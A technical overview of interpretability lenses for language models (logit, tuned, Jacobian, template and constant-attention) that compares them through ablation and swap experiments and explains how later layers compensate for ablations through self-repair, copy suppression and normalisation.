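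Twenty-five prompts are enough to detect only a large effect. In the paired test used for Minerva, the smallest result that gives p below 0.05 is six prompts that differ between the target and the control, all in the same direction (2 × (½)⁶ = 0.031). If an ablation corrects 20% of answers and the control corrects none, about 40 independent prompts give a better than 80% chance of at least six corrections. Five wordings of one fact don't count as five independent prompts.

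A null result may mean that the token vector captures the information poorly. On antonym and translation prompts, *MicroLens* found that swapping token vectors changed the answer at most 7% of the time, while copying the word's whole hidden state succeeded 80–88% of the time. The model was using information at that position, but the token vectors didn't capture it. Gurnee and colleagues likewise found that swaps failed mostly when the hidden state, before the edit, had little similarity to the original word's vector.

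Ablating a single direction may also be too little to reveal an effect. Wang and Reid found an effect when they ablated ten directions but not when they ablated one. A null result is more informative if the ablation is shown to suppress the word elsewhere, copying the whole hidden state changes the answer, and ablating more directions also has no effect.

If the edit succeeds on none of 25 independent prompts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 11% (one-sided 95% bound). The researcher can say that editing this vector at these layers and positions rarely or never changes the answer on prompts of this kind. To say that the model doesn't use the concept, the researcher would also have to rule out that other directions encode it, that copies of it exist at other positions, and that later layers compensate for the edit.

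## Which lens finds the directions the model uses

Each lens gives its own vector for a word, so a test of whether a model uses "Mars" can succeed with one lens and fail with another. Several groups have compared lenses by intervening on the model. Their results favour different lenses, and much of the disagreement arises because they measured different things.

### How the Jacobian lens works

A small change to the hidden state at one layer passes through the remaining layers and changes the final hidden state, both at the same position and at later ones. If the change is small enough, its effect is linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the Jacobian lens by averaging this matrix over positions and passages:

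$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JacobianLens}(h) = \text{LayerNorm}[J_\ell h]\, W_U$$

Here t is the position of the change and t′ is the position of its effect. The average covers 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to output a word with how it uses that word in that prompt. Averaging keeps mainly the general tendency.

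The logit lens is the case where J is the identity matrix I. At the position of the change, the final hidden state is the current one plus all later updates F, so its derivative is:

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = I + \sum_{\text{later layers}} \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

The logit lens keeps the identity term I but omits how later updates change in response and all effects on later positions. No updates remain after the last layer, so the two lenses agree there.

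Averaging can also hide directions that the model uses. If raising the coordinate along a direction makes "Paris" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the average derivative is zero and the lens misses the direction, even if the model depends heavily on it. This fits a finding, cited by Petrowitsch and colleagues, that the Jacobian lens is biased toward directions whose effects grow across layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts.

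### How a better predictor can give a weaker vector

A simplified example shows why a lens can predict well without finding effective vectors. Suppose one token's final logit is y = x + m. The hidden state contains x, which later layers carry to the output, while attention brings in m later from another position. The hidden state also contains a cue c that correlates with m but doesn't affect the output, like the French topic cue in the Eiffel Tower example. Let x, c and m each have a variance of 1, let x be independent of the other two, and let m be 0.6c plus noise.

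A linear lens trained to predict y learns x + 0.6c, which leaves an error variance of 0.64. The Jacobian lens uses only x, because the derivative of y is 1 along x and 0 along c. Its error variance is higher, at 1, because it does not use c to predict what attention will add.

In the coordinates (x, c), the trained lens's token vector is (1, 0.6) and the Jacobian lens's is (1, 0). Mean ablation along (1, 0) removes all of x, and the resulting change in y has a variance of 1. When the ablation is along (1, 0.6), part of it falls on the cue, and the variance is only 1/(1 + 0.6²), or 0.74. For small changes, the KL divergence is proportional to the variance of the logit shifts, so the Jacobian lens's direction has 1.36 times the ablation effect of the trained lens's, even though the Jacobian lens is the worse predictor.

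### Unspoken intermediate steps in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses on six sets of prompts, which they call multihop, association, multilingual, order-of-operations, poetry and typo. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept that the researchers know in advance and that is neither in the prompt nor the model's next token. For example, the model has to identify Mars before answering "red" to one question. All the concepts are single-token words.

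They read each lens at one chosen position and counted a concept as recovered if it appeared among the top k tokens at any layer. They then combined the results for different values of k into one score, which is 1 if the lens always ranks the concept first.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the multihop and association prompts and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, so training a lens to predict that token does little to make it rank the concept highly.

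On the multihop questions, they also projected out each lens's vector for the intermediate word. Removing the Jacobian lens's vector changed the model's output roughly twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the logit lens's or tuned lens's vector. In all three Claude models tested, swapping one intermediate for another along the Jacobian vectors also produced the answer that fitted the new intermediate substantially more often than swapping along the other lenses' vectors.

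The order was nearly reversed for next-token prediction. The tuned lens came closest to the model's own distribution at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was further from it than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, since they didn't design their lens to predict the output.

The factor of two needs some care because projecting out a vector that overlaps more with the hidden state moves the state further. It is also unclear which positions were ablated. The text describes an ablation at the readout position only, while the figure caption describes one at all positions, with an exception for poetry. If the ablation covered all positions, part of the effect may have come from changes outside the readout position.

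The swap results are harder to explain by the size of the edit, because a large arbitrary edit would rarely produce the one answer that fits the new word.

### A correlational lens that works nearly as well

The same paper introduces a template lens, which gives effective vectors without using derivatives. It was built to handle words that span several tokens. For each of about 12,700 common words, the researchers had Claude write passages that end just before the word would naturally appear. They averaged the model's hidden states at the end of those passages, subtracted the mean over all the other words, and multiplied by the inverse of the hidden states' covariance matrix.

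The template lens performed about as well as the Jacobian lens on single-token concepts. Its swaps worked modestly better on one set of multi-step questions and somewhat worse on another. The Jacobian lens's swaps failed much more often on concepts of several tokens, while the template lens's swaps still worked.

Stein's lemma gives a reason to expect this. If x is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and g is a differentiable function of x, then:

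$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)(x-\mu)\big]$$

The left side is an average derivative, which is roughly what the Jacobian lens computes. The right side needs only correlations, and it has the form of a template if g is the probability that the word comes next. So correlations can recover a causal quantity, provided the output depends only on the hidden state.

That condition fails in the example above because y also depends on m, so the right side equals (1, 0.6), the same vector as the trained lens, including the useless cue. In practice, the template lens sometimes predicts the final answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does.

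### The tuned lens in early layers

In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens and the logit lens have almost the same token vectors, with an average cosine of around 0.9. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.9 can still differ considerably, since each has a component of length 0.44 at right angles to the other. But when Gurnee and colleagues removed the learned constant b from the tuned lens, the KL divergence between the two readouts fell to nearly zero, so the translator's matrix A was in effect the identity.

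This matters for ablation because b is not part of a token vector. If A is close to the identity, Aᵀu_t is close to u_t, so ablating the tuned lens's vector for a word is almost the same intervention as ablating the logit lens's vector. It will have almost the same effect on the model, no matter how much better the tuned lens predicts the output. The improvement then comes from b, which is the same for every input, so ablating a direction can't test it.

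The constant can still affect a search for lens directions, such as causal basis extraction, because the lens normalises h + b instead of h. Suppose h has length 1 and b has length 3 at right angles to it. Then h + b has length √10, or about 3.2, so a given change to h shifts the logits about a third as much as it would in the logit lens. By the small-change approximation, and leaving aside the change in token probabilities, a direction's influence on the lens falls to a tenth, even though the model hasn't changed.

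The translator's matrix may not be so close to the identity in the small Pythia models of 2023. An easy check would be to train a lens with A fixed to the identity, so that training changes only b. If this lens did as well as the full tuned lens in a causal test at some layer, the translator's matrix would contribute nothing there.

The Jacobian lens does no better at these depths, where none of the three lenses gives meaningful readouts. Its vectors lie in a low-rank subspace and are nearly perpendicular to those of the other two lenses. From about 38% to 58% of the way through the network, the cosine between its vectors and the logit lens's rises to about 0.7. This is where the Jacobian lens most often shows concepts that the logit lens misses. In the last few layers, all three lenses agree.

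### A lens that keeps the later MLPs

Li and Janson improved on the tuned lens in a different way. Their Optimal Constant Attention lens takes the hidden state at the last token and runs it through the model's own remaining layers, but replaces each later attention output with a learned constant:

$$h_k = h_{k-1} + a_k + \text{MLP}_k(h_{k-1} + a_k)$$

The constants a_k minimise the KL divergence from the model's output. They are the same for every input, so the lens can't learn to predict from a topic cue what attention will add on a particular text. The lens also has far fewer parameters than the tuned lens. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1,600 dimensions, it learns at most about 77,000 for each layer it reads, compared with about 2.6 million for a tuned lens translator.

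It also predicted the output better. Its loss on GPT-2-XL fell below 0.01 around layer 35, a level the tuned lens didn't reach even at the last layer.

Li and Janson then ran both causal tests from 2023. They measured how well the sizes of the changes in the lens and in the model correlate, and how well their directions align. Their lens did better than the tuned lens on both measures at every layer.

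In the main version of the test, they mean-ablated single directions from each lens's own approximate basis. This has the same weakness as the Pythia 160M comparison, since a lens could score better because of its directions or because of its readout. The appendix repeats the test with four other interventions:

- mean ablation along a random direction
- a shift of random size along a random direction, scaled so that the model's average loss is about 0.2
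- a shift of random size along a direction from the lens's basis
- resampling ablation of the top 100 basis directions together

The random directions came from the covariance of the hidden states, without reference to either lens. The constant-attention lens kept its advantage in all four versions, so a better choice of directions can't fully explain it. The lens's readout must also respond to changes more like the model does.

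Some of this advantage is built in, because the lens contains the model's later MLPs and so processes an altered hidden state with many of the same functions as the model. A lens that kept every later layer unchanged would score perfectly on both tests because it would be the model, but we would learn nothing from it beyond the model's output. Causal fidelity therefore can't be the only standard for a lens. The constant-attention lens is also less convenient for testing one word, because it has no single matrix B from which to derive a token vector.

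### Raising a word instead of removing it

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared the logit and tuned lenses with other ways of finding directions, including linear probes, steering vectors (differences between average hidden states on contrasting texts) and sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features and describe each hidden state with a few of them. The comparison used GPT-2-small, Gemma2-2b, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b.

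The researchers chose ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts that could plausibly lead to any of them. For each topic, they increased the matching feature, generated 30 tokens and checked whether the text mentioned the topic. They compared methods at equal edit size, measured as the distance the hidden state moved relative to its length.

The two lenses generally had the highest success rates, except on Gemma2-2b, where a dictionary trained with labelled features could match or beat the logit lens. The probes reached 100% accuracy on their test data but needed much larger edits to change the text. Bhalla and colleagues think the probes had learned spurious correlations. They attribute the sparse autoencoders' weaker results to inaccurate labels. For instance, a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes encoded beans.

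Successful interventions often made the writing less coherent. A Llama model rated each output for coherence, and its ratings correlated well with human ratings. Among outputs that stayed within one point of the normal coherence score, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. Stronger edits made the models repeat the word endlessly. Asking the model to discuss the topic worked better than any of the interventions. Prompting also generally did better on three harder targets: religious references, gendered language and writing in French.

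The logit and tuned lenses were among the best methods for making a model mention a single word. This contradicts the claim by Barez and colleagues, in their survey, that the two lenses are largely of no use for interventions.

Making a model say "coffee" is an easy task for a lens because the lens's vectors come from the weights that score "coffee" in the output. On GPT-2-small, lens edits of a fixed nominal strength were far more successful in late layers, which are close to those weights. An edit that makes the model say a word also shows only that the direction can affect the output. It doesn't show that the model relies on that direction in ordinary text.

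The edit also uses a different vector from the ablation test. Bhalla and colleagues change one token's score and map the result back to a hidden state with a pseudoinverse. For the logit lens, this moves the hidden state in the direction that comes closest to raising that token's logit while leaving all other logits unchanged. The ablation test uses the token vector u_t, which raises the token's logit fastest but also raises the logits of similar words, so success with one vector doesn't guarantee success with the other.

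### Why the tuned lens did well in 2023 and badly in 2026

| Comparison | Models | Intervention | Better lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and colleagues | Pythia 160M | Resampling the top ten lens directions | Tuned over logit |
| Li and Janson | GPT-2-XL | Ablating or shifting basis and random directions | Constant-attention over tuned |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Four open models, up to 8 billion parameters | Raising one named word | Logit and tuned over most other methods |
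| Gurnee and colleagues | Three Claude models | Removing or swapping an unspoken intermediate word | Jacobian over logit and tuned |

The Pythia 160M test favours a lens that shows the model's next-token prediction, which the tuned lens is trained to match. The Claude tests measured whether a lens's vector for "Mars" affects an answer that isn't "Mars". The tuned lens's training does little to ensure this, because its loss depends on the score for "Mars" mainly in texts where "Mars" is a plausible next word. Its vector therefore probably picks out states in which the model is about to output "Mars". The Jacobian lens also counts effects on later positions, which makes it more likely to find states in which "Mars" is available for later use.

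The two results are compatible. In 2023, the tuned lens did better than the logit lens on directions that change the next-token prediction. In 2026, the Jacobian lens did better than both on words that the model uses but doesn't output. The tuned lens and the constant-attention lens are therefore good choices for predicting what the model will output next, and the Jacobian lens is the one to start with for finding steps in its reasoning.

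Predictive fidelity alone is not enough to choose a lens. It rose together with causal fidelity when Li and Janson replaced the tuned lens, but the Jacobian lens had the worst predictions and the most effective vectors. How a lens gets its predictions seems to matter. The constant-attention lens runs more of the model's own computation, which helps in a causal test, but a translator can get its predictions by estimating what other positions will contribute, which doesn't help.

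### How far to trust the Jacobian lens results

The most obvious objection is that the comparison favours the Jacobian lens by design. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* shows that a small step along the lens's vector for a token raises that token's score more, on average across contexts, than a step of the same length in any other direction. A lens built from causal effects should do well in a test of causal effects, just as a lens trained to predict the next token should do well at predicting it.

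This weakens the ablation result more than the swap result. Nobody chose the "Mars" vector for its effect on "red", and the derivatives came from general text, not the test questions. The derivatives also describe the effects of small changes, while a swap can be a large change.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues started with vectors that didn't come from the lens. For 90 two-step questions, they averaged hidden states to build a vector for each intermediate concept, then split it into a combination of 25 Jacobian vectors and a remainder. The Jacobian part typically accounted for 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it produced the expected answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder produced it in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the concept's Jacobian coordinates at their original values. The model therefore used the concepts mostly through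 directions that the lens can express.

Another concern is that the researchers tested their own method on closed models. They released code, prompts and readouts for open models, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the Claude interventions. They checked many variants of the method on Sonnet 4.5, including different ways of averaging and different target layers, and found fairly consistent results. Holding attention patterns fixed while computing the derivatives could increase the causal effect. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens and the tuned lens with as few as 10 passages.

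The best independent support comes from Gemma-3-4B-it, where *MicroLens* found that swaps at the city's name worked far more often with Jacobian vectors than with logit-lens vectors. The random edits used for comparison moved the hidden state by the same amount as the Jacobian swaps, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the swaps' success. Choosing the best layer for each method doesn't explain it either, because the rates changed by at most five percentage points when *MicroLens* chose the layer on half of the pairs and scored the other half.

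Davide and Collovà, by contrast, found that the Jacobian vectors had hardly any advantage in erasing falsehoods in Minerva-7B. Neither study tested the tuned lens, so the evidence that it does poorly on intermediate steps comes from the Claude experiments.

A self-described beginner reported on an internet forum that they had tried and failed to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage on GPT-2. They measured how each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2-small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2-medium. They counted the remaining layer as a win for the Jacobian lens, but the reported ranks are practically tied (221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens). Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 passages instead of 30 made little difference.

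This result mostly agrees with the Claude results, because the Jacobian lens also predicted the next token worse than the logit lens in Claude. The replication included no ablations or swaps and no unspoken intermediate steps, so it doesn't test the causal claim. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

It also found that the Jacobian lens did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, even though the lens's average includes effects on later positions. In GPT-2-medium, the gap was wider for the later tokens than for the nearest one. This may be a poor test of how well a lens detects planned output, because ordinary text is full of commas and common words, which a lens can predict well without reading anything specific. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the lens works well on models with only a few hundred million parameters.

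None of these experiments applied the two tests from 2023, on the sizes and directions of changes in a lens's readout, to the Jacobian lens. Its directions could have large effects on the model even if its readout changed quite differently from the model's output. Such a mismatch is likely, because the lens predicts that output poorly. Testing all four lenses on one open model, with the same altered hidden states, would show whether the lens with the most effective vectors also gives the most faithful readout.

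## When later layers compensate for the ablation

Later layers compute their updates from the hidden state they receive, so an ablation also changes what they add. These new updates can push the model's output back towards its original value, which researchers call self-repair. The model's output then changes less than the lens's output, and the direction looks less important to the model than it did through the lens.

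### Direct effect and total effect

The direct effect of an ablation is the change in the output when every later component keeps its original output. The total effect is the change when later components respond freely. The difference between them is the compensation:

$$\text{compensation} = \text{total effect} - \text{direct effect}$$

Suppose an ablation directly lowers the logit for "Paris" by 2.0, and later attention heads then add 1.4 more to it than they did before. The direct effect is −2.0, the compensation is 1.4 and the total effect is −0.6.

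Leaving normalisation aside, a logit lens at the ablated layer shows the full fall of 2.0 logits. This is the direct effect of the ablation, because the lens leaves out updates from later layers. Those layers compensate for part of the fall, so the model's output logit falls by only 0.6 and the lens appears to overstate the direction's role.

KL divergence makes the gap look wider because, for small changes, it grows with the square of the logit shifts. If later layers restore 70% of every shift, 30% remains, and the divergence falls to 0.3², or 9%, of what it would have been. If later layers restored the same share for every direction, the Spearman correlation in the lens-against-model plot would be the same as if they had restored nothing.

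The Jacobian lens and the tuned lens can partly account for compensation. The Jacobian lens averages the derivatives of later updates, so if later layers cancel 70% of any change along a direction, it shows a fall of 0.6 logits instead of 2.0. The tuned lens can learn the same reduction because it is trained to match the final output. For both lenses, compensation causes a mismatch mainly when it varies between texts or isn't proportional to the change.

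### How much later layers restore

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts, then measured the logit of the token the model had originally ranked first.

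The researchers expected total effects to be at least as large as direct effects, because damage to one layer could also disrupt later ones. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating direct effects to compensation explained 92% of the variance.

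Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, they resampled one head's output at a time over a million tokens from the Pile and measured the logit of the correct next token. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, even on just the 2% of tokens where a head had its largest direct effect.

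The amount of repair varied widely from token to token. For some heads, the direct effect barely correlated with the change in the output. On some tokens, the correct answer's logit rose after the ablation, so later components had restored more than the head contributed. An average can hide this variation. If later layers restored 140% of the loss on half the tokens and none of it on the other half, the average would be 70%.

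Repair may also weaken as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name from the prompt and compared models at the point where this directly removed 0.5 logits from the difference. In Pythia-410M, later components restored about 0.55 logits, so the difference ended slightly higher than it began. In Pythia-12B, they restored only about 0.12.

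These results come from one kind of prompt, but they matter for the 2023 lens tests, which used Pythia 160M and 410M. If repair is generally stronger in small models, a lens was more likely to look unfaithful in those models than in large ones. A weak response to ablation in a large model would then be somewhat better evidence that the lens relied on a cue the model doesn't use.

### Attention layers, MLPs and neurons

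A later attention layer can compensate for an ablation by contributing more to the answer. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention in layer 18 on one prompt, the attention in layer 20 raised the answer's logit more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn such backups from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't explain the effect there.

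Some late MLPs normally lower the leading token's logit, so they can also compensate for an ablation by lowering it less. Suppose an attention head adds 1.0 to that logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. McGrath and colleagues found that attention accounted for much of the response to early ablations, while nearly all of the response at layer 23 came from MLPs.

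Rushing and Nanda traced part of the MLP response to small sets of neurons. They ablated one late head in Llama-7B and looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. On more than 40% of these tokens, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP layer compensated for at least 10% of that effect. But the neurons differed between prompts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens, so researchers can't prevent repair by switching off one fixed set of neurons.

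Some attention heads lower the logit of a word the model is about to predict, which researchers call copy suppression. Gupta and colleagues ablated ten name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL and found that later components restored 0.97 logits. Other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51 logits, copy-suppression heads contributed 0.32 by suppressing the name less, and the final normalisation contributed 0.14.

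Copy suppression may also affect lens readouts in ordinary runs. In the four smaller Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues found that the correct name's lead was larger in logit lens readouts at middle layers than at the output. They suggest that suppression heads develop to correct this excess, but their observations of training don't establish it. In the two largest models, the lead was largest at the output.

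### Repair by the final normalisation

An ablation can also appear to be partly repaired when no later component changes its output. Suppose a logit of 11 consists of 2 from the ablated direction and 9 from everything else. The ablation removes the 2 and shortens the final vector by 10%. The model divides by the vector's length, so the remaining 9 becomes 9/0.9, or 10, and the logit falls by 1 instead of 2.

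With S and S′ as the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, Rushing and Nanda write the change as:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

In the example, S/S′ is 1/0.9, so the two terms are 1.22 and −2.22, which add up to −1.

They measured S/S′ for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across models and layers, they estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. They describe this figure, which they calculated after capping each token's share between 0% and 100%, as a rough indication.

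Two newer studies found that normalisation contributed less. In the GPT-2 XL experiment, it restored at most 0.21 logits. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute to normalisation at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

Part of the difference may come from the choice of measure. Rushing and Nanda followed one token's logit, while the newer studies compared competing answers. Rescaling raises the logits of the competing answers too. If "London" has a logit of 6 in the example, the ablation reduces the lead of "Paris" from 5 to 3. Rescaling then raises "Paris" from 9 to 10 and "London" from 6 to 6.67, so the lead recovers only to 3.33. Since probabilities depend on differences between logits, a KL comparison would also show less repair than the single logit does.

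Normalisation can also make the logit lens show a larger fall than the direct effect, even if no later component compensates. Hidden states tend to get longer with depth, so the lens divides a change at an early layer by a smaller number than the model does at the end.

### Counterweights and backups

Two kinds of compensation can produce the same total effect. A counterweight opposes the direction in ordinary runs and stops when an ablation removes the direction. A backup is inactive until the direction is removed, then takes over.

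| | Combined contribution before ablation | Combined contribution after ablation | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Backup | 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.6 |

If later layers act as a counterweight, the direction adds a net 0.6 logits in an ordinary run, so a logit lens reading of 2.0 overstates its role and the ablation measures it correctly. If they act as a backup, the direction adds the full 2.0 logits in an ordinary run, so the lens reading is correct and the ablation understates the direction's role.

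Halving the direction's contribution can distinguish a proportional counterweight from a backup that takes over only when the direction is nearly gone. The output would fall by 0.3 with the counterweight, because the counterweight also halves, and by 1.0 with the backup, because the backup has not yet taken over.

Ahmad and colleagues ran a test of this kind on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps towards their values on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. At each step, they measured how much later neurons and other directions contributed to the verdict. They fitted this line to each one:

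$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

E is the later direction's contribution, and "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the altered neurons. λ is 1 in the original run, 0 halfway to the opposite statement's value, and −1 at that value. A direction with a negative γ is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the original signal weakens.

Of the 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights, which opposed the original signal, and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. A backup that stayed inactive until the signal disappeared would have produced a bend instead of a line. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent repair is opposition that was present before the ablation.

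Repair may vary so much between tokens because later layers offset an activation in proportion to its size. Resampling changes the activation by a different amount each time, so the offset also changes by a different amount.

The ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers chose later directions whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. Their main experiments cover only one task at one answer position. They also tested GPT-2 Small on a name task like the one above, where earlier researchers had described backup heads. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven were counterweights. The other three may work by a different mechanism.

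Layers also oppose one another in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven open model families, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's contribution, with typical cosines between −0.15 and −0.3. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so a lens test on GPT-2 could miss problems that the pattern causes in other models.

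Scaling one layer's contribution up or down changed the next layer's opposing contribution roughly in proportion. Removing the first layer's contribution completely sometimes caused the next layer to add a vector pointing in the same direction as the removed contribution, partly replacing it.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues measured how a layer responds to small changes along different directions, and found that it selectively reverses some of them. For many of the strongest components of the previous layer's contribution, the response was close to −1 times the change, so it nearly cancelled the change. A lens applied between the two layers would detect such a component, but ablating it there would have little effect after the next layer. The component could still matter if the next layer used it for something else while removing it.

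### From components to lens directions

Most studies of self-repair ablated heads, MLPs or whole layers. Several components can write to a lens direction, so ablating it removes what all earlier components wrote along it but leaves what they wrote along other directions. When a single head is ablated, everything it wrote is removed, but its inputs remain available to later heads that can perform the same function. Repair could therefore be weaker or stronger after ablating a direction than after ablating a head.

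McGrath and colleagues left open the question of repair for single directions. Ahmad and colleagues came closer to answering it by studying individual neurons and directions in the weights, but they altered the outputs of one or two components rather than a coordinate of the whole residual stream.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives evidence that later layers can move a concept into lens directions after an intervention outside those directions. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. To build a vector for each concept, they asked the model to talk about the concept, took the hidden state just before its reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. As in their two-step experiment, they split each vector into a Jacobian part, here made of 16 vectors, and a remainder.

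The Jacobian part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. The researchers swapped one concept for another along either the Jacobian part or the remainder, using edits of the same size. The new concept entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials for the Jacobian part and 5% for the remainder.

Swaps along the remainder succeeded 5% of the time. Success fell to zero when the relevant Jacobian-lens coordinates were clamped, or held at their original values at every position and layer. The few successful swaps had evidently worked because later layers turned the new concept into Jacobian-lens coordinates.

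The same process could undo an ablation. If someone removes the component of "soccer" along its Jacobian vector, later layers might rebuild that component from the other 93% of the concept's representation. The experiment used swaps, not ablations, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. The rate probably depends on the task, because swaps along the remainder succeeded much more often on two-step questions.

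### Three explanations for a weak response

If ablating a direction changes the lens's output a lot and the model's only a little, there are three main explanations. The lens may have relied on a correlate that the model doesn't use. Later layers may have compensated for the loss. Or the same information may have existed along another direction or at another position, so later layers still had access to it.

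The possible explanations for a weak response depend on the lens. With the logit lens, if we ignore normalisation, an ablation that changes a word's score must have the same direct effect on the model's output, so a weak response means that later layers offset the change. With the tuned lens or the Jacobian lens, a word's lens vector can be nearly perpendicular to its unembedding vector. Ablating the lens vector may then have almost no direct effect, so all three explanations are possible.

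Four checks help to separate them.

| Check | Correlate only | Repair | Another copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze later components | Effect stays small | Effect grows | Effect stays small |
| Clamp the direction in later layers | Effect stays small | Effect grows if repair restores the direction | Effect grows if later layers move the copy into the direction |
| Ablate at successive layers | Effect stays small | Effect grows once the repairing layer has passed | Effect stays small while another copy is available |
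| Read the lens at later layers | Difference fades without a response from later components | Difference shrinks where a component responds | Difference may shrink as later layers read the copy |

These are the simplest expected results, and each check can change the model's behaviour in ways that imitate one of the explanations.

### Freezing later components

The experimenter freezes a component by storing its output from a run without the ablation and inserting that output into the ablated run. If the component was compensating for the ablation, freezing it should increase the ablation's effect.

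Gupta and colleagues did this at the answer position. They first froze the heads that had compensated most, which they call backup heads, then froze the copy-suppression heads as well. The table shows how much the correct name's lead fell, in logits. A negative number means the lead increased.

| Model | Removed directly | No heads frozen | Backup heads frozen | Both kinds frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
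| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In Pythia-410M, freezing both kinds of heads exposed nearly all of the direct loss. Large models still compensate, since freezing the backup heads in Pythia-12B increased the damage by about 0.3 logits, even though the net repair in that model was small.

In Pythia-2.8B, the loss with both kinds of heads frozen was twice the amount that the ablation removed directly. The frozen heads kept their outputs from a run without the ablation, while the remaining components responded to a mixture of signals from the two runs. Some of the extra loss may therefore come from the freezing itself.

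Freezing every later component prevents compensation, but leaves only the ablation's direct effect. The test would then miss the role of many Jacobian-lens vectors, which influence the answer through later layers. In the *MicroLens* experiments on Gemma, the direction for "Texas" affected the answer because later layers used it to find "Austin". If those layers were frozen, the direction would appear unused.

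Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation scaling factor during an ablation. The lens's scaling factor needs to be frozen too, since the lens also normalises the altered hidden state. Otherwise, the comparison removes rescaling from the model's output but keeps it in the lens's. Freezing the factor also gives the final vector a length it would not normally have in the model.

### Clamping the direction

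A clamp holds the direction at its replacement value in every later layer, so later components can't restore the original value. If the ablation has a larger effect with the clamp than without it, those components may have been writing the information back.

Like any ablation at several layers, the clamp also removes anything else that later layers write along that direction, such as information that attention brings in from another position. If the lens has a separate vector for each layer, the experimenter should clamp each layer along its own vector.

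A useful comparison leaves the original layer alone and clamps only the later ones. If this changes the output as much as the full intervention, the growth in effect came from what later layers normally write along the direction, and it is not evidence of repair.

### Ablating at successive layers

The experimenter can also repeat the test at successive layers, ablating at only one layer in each run. If attention in layer 20 compensates for an ablation at layer 18, an ablation after layer 20 should have a larger effect, because layer 20 has already run.

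The effect of an ablation can grow with depth even if later layers don't compensate, because ablating a token vector in late layers may keep the model from outputting that word. The effect can also shrink with depth because the information has already moved to another position.

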